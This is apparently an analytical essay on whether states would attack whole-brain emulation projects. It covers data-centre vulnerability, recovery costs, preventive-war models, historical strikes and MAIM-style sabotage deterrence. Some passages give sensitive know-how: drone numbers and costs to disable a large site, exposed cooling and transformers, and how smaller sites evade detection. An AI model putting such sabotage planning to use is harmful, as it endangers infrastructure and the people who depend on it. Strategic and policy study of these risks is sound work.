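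AWS divides each region into zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which standard recovery plans did not allow for. More strikes followed, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported that repairs would take several months. But in September AWS said it could not restore the resources and data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The danger of further attacks may have caused some of the delay, so a site far from the fighting might recover sooner.

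The recovery times below are rough judgements.

| Threat | Scale of attack | Likely recovery time | Recorded case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones or missiles | Perhaps dozens of hits on a large site | Months if the buildings survive, about two years if not | The AWS sites in the Gulf, 2026 |
| Loss of grid power | A few substations | Days to weeks, or a year or more if large transformers need replacing | Gunfire damaged 17 transformers in California in 2013, and repairs took 27 days |
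| Loss of cooling | Damage to the equipment or its controls | Hours for a fault, months for destroyed equipment | A cooling failure near Chicago halted futures trading for more than ten hours in November 2025 |
| Cut cables | Several cuts at once | Days on land, weeks at sea | Two Baltic Sea cables failed in November 2024 and were working again within two weeks |
| Sabotage from inside | One or a few people | Days to months | The FBI arrested a man in 2021 who planned to bomb an Amazon data centre in Virginia |
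| Blockade of chip supplies | A navy or an export ban | As long as the blockade lasts | American export controls on China since 2022 |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival could sabotage a threatening AI project fairly easily, with anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on its data centres. Their argument is about AI, but emulations would need the same buildings. A rough calculation supports them for a single site. Suppose, for illustration, that fifty hits would disable a large site, and that only a tenth of the drones get through, the share RUSI found for Ukrainian drones against well-defended targets. The attacker would need 500 drones, which would cost $17.5 million at $35,000 each. A site like Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion to replace, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt.

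Distance protects data centres less than it seems to, because attackers can launch drones from nearby. A data centre in Memphis is out of range of most drones launched from Russia or China, but in June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia by truck and attacked bombers at several bases, including one in Siberia.

Cutting the power would be a less direct way to stop the work. Data centres usually have diesel generators, but Epoch AI notes that backup capacity at the largest AI sites is increasingly likely to fall well short of peak demand. Even full backup would be hard to sustain, because a site drawing 1.5 gigawatts would burn roughly nine million litres of diesel a day, or about 300 tanker loads. A government could cut off homes and factories first to keep its emulations running, but that would not help if the attacker had destroyed the transformers feeding the site. Russia's campaign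 against Ukraine's energy system, which had disabled almost half of it by late 2022, shows that a large attacker can do this kind of damage repeatedly.

Most modern AI data centres produce so much heat that some of their cooling equipment has to be outdoors, where it is exposed to attack. Epoch AI finds new sites in commercial satellite images by looking for cooling units, generators and substations, so a rival government could presumably find them too. Chips switch themselves off when they overheat, so a cooling failure would normally stop the emulations without destroying the hardware.

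Cutting the data cables would cause less disruption. An emulated physicist could keep thinking without an outside connection, but emulations directing drones or waiting for laboratory results could not continue their work.

A blockade would also leave existing computers running, but it would stop the workforce from growing and make losses hard to replace. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in AI data centres, so a war over Taiwan could hurt every state with emulations. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. But blockades don't keep out every chip. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That would be enough for 33 emulations, or 15 without pruning.

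### Why whole emulations can spread out but one cannot

Suppose a state splits one emulation between two sites, with half of the brain at each. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the fibre is $L$ kilometres long and every brain signal between the two halves normally takes at least $\delta$ milliseconds to arrive, the emulation can run at no more than

$$v = \frac{200\,\delta}{L}$$

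times real time. If some signals have to arrive by the next step of the simulation, $\delta$ is 0.1 milliseconds. Dividing the brain where its connections are slow, perhaps between the left and right hemispheres, might raise $\delta$ to about 5, although that is probably generous because some connections are faster.

| Length of fibre | Top speed if $\delta$ is 0.1 ms | Top speed if $\delta$ is 5 ms |
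|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 1 | 50 (other limits apply first) |
| 500 km | 0.04 | 2 |
| 5,000 km | 0.004 | 0.2 |

An emulation that could run at five times real time in one building would therefore run at twice real time at most if split between two sites 500 kilometres apart, and possibly at only a twenty-fifth of real time. It would also be easier to stop, since it would need both sites. If each site independently had an even chance of surviving an attack, the split emulation would have only a one-in-four chance of continuing to run.

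Separate emulations can work at different sites because colleagues need to exchange only words, drawings and data. A message takes 25 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres. An emulation running at five times real time would experience that as an eighth of a second, which is no worse than the delay on a slow phone line.

Spreading fifty emulations over ten sites would make it much harder to stop them all. If an attack on any one site has a 90 percent chance of success, independently of the others, a rival has a 90 percent chance of stopping fifty emulations in one place but only a 35 percent chance of stopping all ten groups of five. If the rival can attack every site, however, the average loss is 45 emulations in both cases. Dispersal reduces the average loss only if the rival has too few weapons to attack every site or can't find them all. It is plausible that a rival couldn't find them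 all, because each group of five would draw about 85 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find. An intelligence agency would probably find more of them than Epoch AI can, especially if it had a spy in the project.

### What protection would cost

These prices are approximate, and those for dispersal and burial rest on illustrative assumptions.

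| Defence | Price | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three stored copies in different places | $210,000 a month per emulation | A copy needs chips to run on |
| Ten small sites for fifty emulations | $2 billion, if small buildings cost 20 percent more | More places to guard |
| Gas turbines on site | About $2 billion per gigawatt | The site still needs a gas pipeline |
| One Patriot air-defence battery with missiles | About $1.1 billion | Cheap drones can use up expensive missiles |
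| Burial | $24 billion per gigawatt, if it triples building costs | The heat still has to get out |

Some of these defences work against each other. A Patriot battery would add only about 2 percent to the cost of a site like Colossus 2, but giving one to each of ten small sites would cost $11 billion and reveal their locations. A state that dispersed its emulations would probably do better to rely on secrecy and cheaper guns and interceptors.

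The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Burial would help protect the chips, but an attacker could still interrupt the work by hitting the cooling equipment at the surface. The owners would then have to replace pumps and fans rather than computers, which account for about two-thirds of a site's cost. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting AI sites far from cities, which would spare civilians in an attack but would not keep the site running.

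### Losing the computers without losing the people

Stored copies are the cheapest protection, but organisations sometimes go without them. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no outside backup because of their size. An unpruned emulation is about four times as large. The Gulf strikes also destroyed data that customers had kept only in the damaged zones. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand. Copies of an emulation would therefore need to be in different regions, not just different buildings.

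Storing three copies of the emulation would cost less per month than running it for six hours. The copies would always be slightly out of date, because sending 3.5 petabytes over a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes about 19 hours. If the operators started a new copy each day, the latest complete one could be almost two days old, which is about nine days of experience at five times real time. An emulation restored from it would lose those memories, but the project could save its notes and designs separately within seconds.

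The restored emulation then needs computers to run on. The United States would have about 29 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 if it held 72 percent of the forecast world stock. Fifty emulations need one million of these, or less than 4 percent. If an attack destroyed their site, the government could take over part of a commercial one and perhaps have them working again within days. It would have to prepare the software beforehand, because many commercial sites use Google or Amazon chips instead of Nvidia's. To keep fifty emulations from running anywhere in the country, a rival would have to disable more than 96 percent of American AI computing.

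A large workforce would have no such reserve. If most of a country's chips were already running emulations, losing a site would shrink the workforce until new chips arrived. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about two million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, that product line alone could replace the chips in Colossus 2 in about ten weeks. Installing them would take longer. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between finishing a building's roof and starting operations, and the buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of construction, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

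China would recover much more slowly from a loss of that size. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia supplies about 12 million H100-equivalents this year, Huawei would supply under half a million, and replacing 1.475 million would take at least three years at that rate. Imported chips could shorten this. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million imported Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Without imports, China could lose a lead of one or two years because it lacked the chips to run its emulated scientists, even though their stored files were undamaged.

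## Would rivals attack before the lead could be used?

A nuclear-armed rival would probably try to sabotage a leading emulation project in secret before it considered bombing the project. The best-known strikes on nuclear programmes all hit countries that had no nuclear weapons, whereas the leader in emulation would most likely be the United States or China. War is still possible, because a rival that wanted to stop the project for good would have to act before anyone knew what the emulations could do.

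### Why a promise of restraint would not be enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains one reason they may fail. A state that is growing stronger can promise to leave its neighbour alone, but once it has grown, nobody can hold it to the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be invaded.

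In Fearon's model, a rising state A makes demands on a declining state B in every period. A would win a war with probability $p_1$ now and $p_2$ later. B values each period at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, and a war would cost it $c_B$. B attacks if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B (1-\delta)^2 ,$$

that is, if the coming shift in power is large compared with the cost of fighting.

Suppose the thing in dispute is worth 1 a year and $\delta$ is 0.9, so that owning it for ever is worth 10. A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 40 to 80 percent, and a war would cost B 1. If B attacks now, it expects 60 percent of 10, less the cost of 1, which is 5. If B waits, A can give it at most 1 this year. From next year, A will leave B only what B could get by fighting then, which is 20 percent of 10, less 1, or 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.9, so B attacks. Both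 states would be better off if A could guarantee B 60 percent every year, but A has no way to do so.

Preventive motives have been common. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914, arguing that fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders readier to risk war but probably did not cause it alone, since they also hoped at first that Russia would back down.

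Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism when states fight over something that would strengthen whoever gets it. A leader in emulation might start such a war by demanding control of its rival's chip supply, since giving in would weaken the rival in every later dispute.

### When an attack would look worthwhile

A rival should attack if the expected result of fighting now, less its cost, is better than the expected result of waiting. Let $r$ be the chance that the lead is real, meaning that it would let the leader dominate the rival if nobody stopped it, and let $V$ be the loss the rival would then suffer. An attack stops the project with probability $a$ and brings nuclear retaliation with probability $n$. Retaliation would cost $N$, and all the other costs of attacking come to $c$. The condition is

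$$-(1-a)\,rV - (c + nN) > -rV ,$$

which simplifies to

$$a\,r\,V > c + nN .$$

The left side is the danger that an attack removes, and the right side is the expected loss from attacking. In the table, $V$ is 100, $N$ is 300 and $c$ is 5. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Lead is real ($r$) | Attack works ($a$) | Nuclear retaliation ($n$) | Danger removed | Expected cost | Attack? |
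|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 60% | 5% | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Lead less likely to be real | 20% | 60% | 5% | 12 | 20 | No |
| Attack less likely to work | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15 | 20 | No |
| Retaliation more likely | 50% | 60% | 10% | 30 | 35 | No |
| Near-certain threat and a reliable attack | 90% | 90% | 20% | 81 | 65 | Yes |
| Weak early emulations, no nuclear risk | 5% | 60% | 0% | 3 | 5 | No |

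The decision in the starting case is fragile. It changes if the chance that the lead is real falls below a third, or if the chance of nuclear retaliation rises above about 8 percent.

The last row is probably closest to the truth for the first fifty emulations, because they would add little to a large weapons programme. But $r$ is whatever the rival's leaders believe, which may be quite different. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays on the similar problem of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In one, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, whether or not they are right. A project that exaggerated its progress to attract funding could therefore put itself in danger.

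Leaders may also accept more risk than this arithmetic justifies. If the chance of retaliation were one in three, the nuclear term alone would be 100, as large as the whole loss from being dominated, so no attack could be worth it. Yet *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) reports that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis "between one in three and even". His estimate covered any war with the Soviet Union, which might have stayed conventional, but this was still an enormous risk to run over missiles that did not yet give a decisive advantage.

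### What states have done

| Target | What happened | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Delay to its programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–1950 | Some Americans called for preventive war, but the government refused | Not until August 1949 | None |
| China, 1963–1964 | American officials studied strikes and decided against them | Not until October 1964 | None |
| China, 1969 | Soviet officials hinted at an attack but did not carry it out | Yes, a few | None |
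| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | No | Disputed |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites, then attacked again eight months later | No | Months to about two years |

The mathematician John von Neumann was the best-known American advocate of preventive war. He was sure that Soviet spies had many of the details of the bomb and that war would follow once the Soviet Union had built its own. A remark often attributed to him is "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The US government officially rejected preventive war in 1950, and when the navy secretary called for it in a speech that August, the administration disavowed the speech.

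In terms of the condition for attacking, von Neumann put $r$ close to 1. Even if he was right, $a$ was low, because the United States had few bombs for most of those years and did not know where many Soviet nuclear sites were. The case suggests that a democracy may refuse to attack even when it alone has the weapon, but the refusal was easier because an attack might well have failed.

The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border that March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, and got no encouragement. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had little means of hitting Moscow. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union was bluffing. It may have got what it wanted without attacking, since China agreed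 to border talks that autumn. This is the closest match to an emulation race between nuclear powers, and it suggests that even a small arsenal can deter a much stronger attacker.

In June 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a raid that took minutes, and Iraq could not retaliate effectively. Israel struck before the reactor began operating, partly because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. Iraq then set up a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which continued until the Gulf War of 1991. Supporters of the raid argue that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb by that war. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making one, and that the raid replaced a visible project with a hidden one. Both could be right, because a raid can delay one route to a weapon and make a government more determined to find another.

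Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Inspectors also lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Israel and the United States attacked again at the end of February 2026, and Iran's retaliation included the drones that hit Amazon's data centres. A state that attacks once may therefore have to keep attacking, and the country it attacks may retaliate against targets outside the attacker's territory.

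These cases can't provide a reliable rate of attack, because governments keep many of their plans secret. But they suggest that states consider preventive attacks more often than they carry them out, and that a successful strike usually delays a programme without ending it.

For an emulation project, the delay would depend heavily on when the attack came. A rival that destroyed the scanning centre before it had finished scanning the first brain might gain a year or more, because the leader would have to replace thousands of microscopes and start again. Once there were stored copies elsewhere, the leader would lose only computers in an attack. The best time to attack would therefore be before the first emulation had run, when rivals would have the least evidence that emulation would matter.

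### Hanson and Shulman on whether emulation leads to war

*Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson 2008) prompted a long argument between Hanson and Shulman on this question. Shulman expected states "with the ability to safely disarm all other states" to tend to do so, partly for economic reasons. A government usually gains by trading with foreigners or taxing them, which gives it a selfish reason not to destroy them. That reason would disappear if emulations could do the same work for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

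Hanson, who expected firms and states to adopt emulation to save money, replied that emulation was unlike nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war. In a later post, *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson argued that people can describe any large new technology as a fight to the death, and that this description becomes true once a powerful group believes it. That group then stops trading and puts everything into winning, so the others have to do the same. Hanson therefore wanted writers to be careful about discussing emulation in these terms.

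Yudkowsky answered that beliefs have this power only in some conditions. If technology advances smoothly, nobody can take over, whatever people believe. If it advances in a sudden jump, whoever makes the jump first can take over, even if everyone was friendly beforehand. The outcome depends on whether people share what they learn only in cases between these extremes.

Hanson is more convincing about the first emulations, which at $40,000 an hour would not even be a cheap way to get work done. Shulman's argument also depends heavily on being able to disarm a nuclear power safely, and nobody has shown how faster research would make that possible. But Hanson conceded that a state with good reason to think others were preparing for total war might have to prepare too, so one frightened government would be enough to start such preparations.

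A reader of Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* suggested that Hanson was writing about the years just after emulation arrives and Yudkowsky about a later time of much faster change. That seems right, but by Fearon's logic, a rival that expected the later period to be dangerous would want to attack during the earlier one, while it still could.

The attack might also come from the leader. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that in standard models a rising state keeps the peace while its power grows, and that Germany and Japan in the Second World War do not fit this pattern. The RAND paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. Israel's raids fit that finding, because Israel was the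 only nuclear-armed state in its region and attacked states that seemed to be seeking nuclear weapons. A leader in emulation might similarly sabotage a rival's microscopes, which would be much less risky than attacking its missiles.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, infers from the RAND paper that explaining powerful AI to leaders could make an attack more likely, because the danger of war rises if they believe in it. Clark doesn't think this is a decisive reason to stay silent. An accurate briefing on emulation in the next few years would probably calm leaders, since they would learn that nobody has emulated even a mouse.

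### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of preventive attack to create stability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and expecting this should deter states from trying. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of stopping the project before it succeeds.

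In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American lead in artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that surpasses people in every strategically important field, to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay the American project by at least six months. If that happened, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent. A rival has much less reason to expect a lead in early emulations to leave it powerless. If the first estimate were 20 percent, for illustration, and the others stayed the same, the result would be about 7 percent.

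A common objection is that an AI project never reaches a clear point at which it becomes dangerous enough to attack, because the leader can add computers and improve its models a little at a time. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do to be shot down, but Russia is more cautious than it would be if it knew NATO would never fire. A rival could also begin with small acts of sabotage, which would show the leader where the limits were.

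This objection is weaker for emulation at first. A government that wanted emulated people would have to order thousands of microscopes, probably emulate a mouse, and then scan a human brain. Rivals could name any of these steps as a limit. Once the first human emulation works, the objection applies in full, because going from fifty emulations to five thousand would mostly take more chips.

Another objection is that rivals can't see enough of what the leader is doing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can measure a data centre's capacity but not what its computers are running. Emulations would be just as hard to identify, since they could run in the same data centres as commercial AI. The scanning centre would be easier to spot, but a government could divide the microscopes among hospitals and universities and call the work medical research. A rival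 would need spies to find out what was going on, as it would with AI.

Hiding progress doesn't necessarily protect the leader. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models states that choose whether to invest in new weapons. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of attack deters it and there is peace. If they may miss it, the investor is tempted to present them with a finished weapon, and the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it exists. Such an attack can be a mistake, as in Iraq in 2003, when the American-led coalition said it was removing weapons of mass destruction and inspectors later found no active programme to build them. A secret crash programme like the one in Shulman's scenario, or a rumour of one, could expose a state to the same mistake.

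The most serious objection, which applies to emulation almost unchanged, is escalation. Delaney lists possible attacks ranging from hacking, through hired criminals, assassinations and conventional missiles, to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across a continent. A rival would start at the low end, but the leader might not know how far the rival meant to go. Data centres also support banks, hospitals and armed forces, so an attack meant to stop a few emulations could look like the start of a larger war.

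Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing for a decisive advantage is self-defeating because, if the advantage is as valuable as its supporters say, rivals have good reason to risk a limited attack and hope that it doesn't lead to nuclear war. The leader avoids this danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can still win the race. The argument applies to emulation only to the extent that rivals believe emulation would bring such an advantage. A government can't easily persuade its own parliament that it would while persuading rivals that they have nothing to fear.

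Small, deniable sabotage is the most likely result. Mueller notes that the victim of a covert attack may be unable to prove who carried it out, which makes the victim's threats of retaliation less convincing. In the condition for attacking, secrecy lowers both $c$ and $n$. If a hacking operation had a cost of 1, no nuclear risk and only a 30 percent chance of working, it would be worthwhile whenever $r$ was above about 3 percent.

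Some writers would rather not rely on these threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning or slowing the race. For a state without emulations, resilience would mean protecting its nuclear forces and computers. If it felt that these were secure, it could let its rival go ahead.

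### Could inspection or sharing remove the motive?

In the starting case above, a rival stops wanting to attack once it puts the chance that the lead is real below one in three. The leader could lower that estimate by letting inspectors in or by giving away part of its advantage. Shulman preferred treaties backed by inspection to trusting the leader's motives.

Inspection has worked best on things that are easy to see and have few civilian uses. In the essays collected by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is hard to control because its military and civilian forms are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from ordinary commercial AI.

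Emulation falls somewhere between these views. Inspectors could count microscopes and watch for preserved human brains without learning much about other industries. Checking data centres would be harder. An emulation would fill the chips' memory while leaving the circuits that AI training relies on mostly idle, so meters on the chips might identify it, though nobody has tried this. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discusses how controlling thinking software differs from controlling nuclear weapons. One obvious difference is that emulations, unlike plutonium, can be copied, so a state could give up fifty of them and keep a hidden file from which to restart them all.

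Inspection can also backfire. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns that a country might become more worried when it learns how far its rival has got. The leader also has reason to refuse inspection, because an inspector who can confirm what an emulation does may learn how to build one.

Emulations might make some promises easier to check. In an essay on groups of identical emulations, Shulman describes testing their loyalty partly through staged situations, and suggests that the copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values could change. A leader could therefore invite its rival to test whether the emulations running the leader's weapons laboratories would refuse to plan a first strike. No human government can offer such evidence about its own staff. But the rival would need to know that the copies it tested were the ones at work, and the leader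 could replace them once it felt strong enough.

Sharing the technology would deal with the commitment problem more directly. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away some sources of its new strength, because that can save it from attack. European powers once did something similar when a state that had taken territory let the others make gains too. The leader in emulation could scan the rival's experts in its own centre, or run a joint centre under shared guard. It would have to hand over both the emulation files and the means to run them, since a rival without enough chips would still fall behind.

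A state that wanted emulations for medicine or industry could accept these terms, but not one that wanted military superiority, because anything that reassured its rival would have to take that superiority away.
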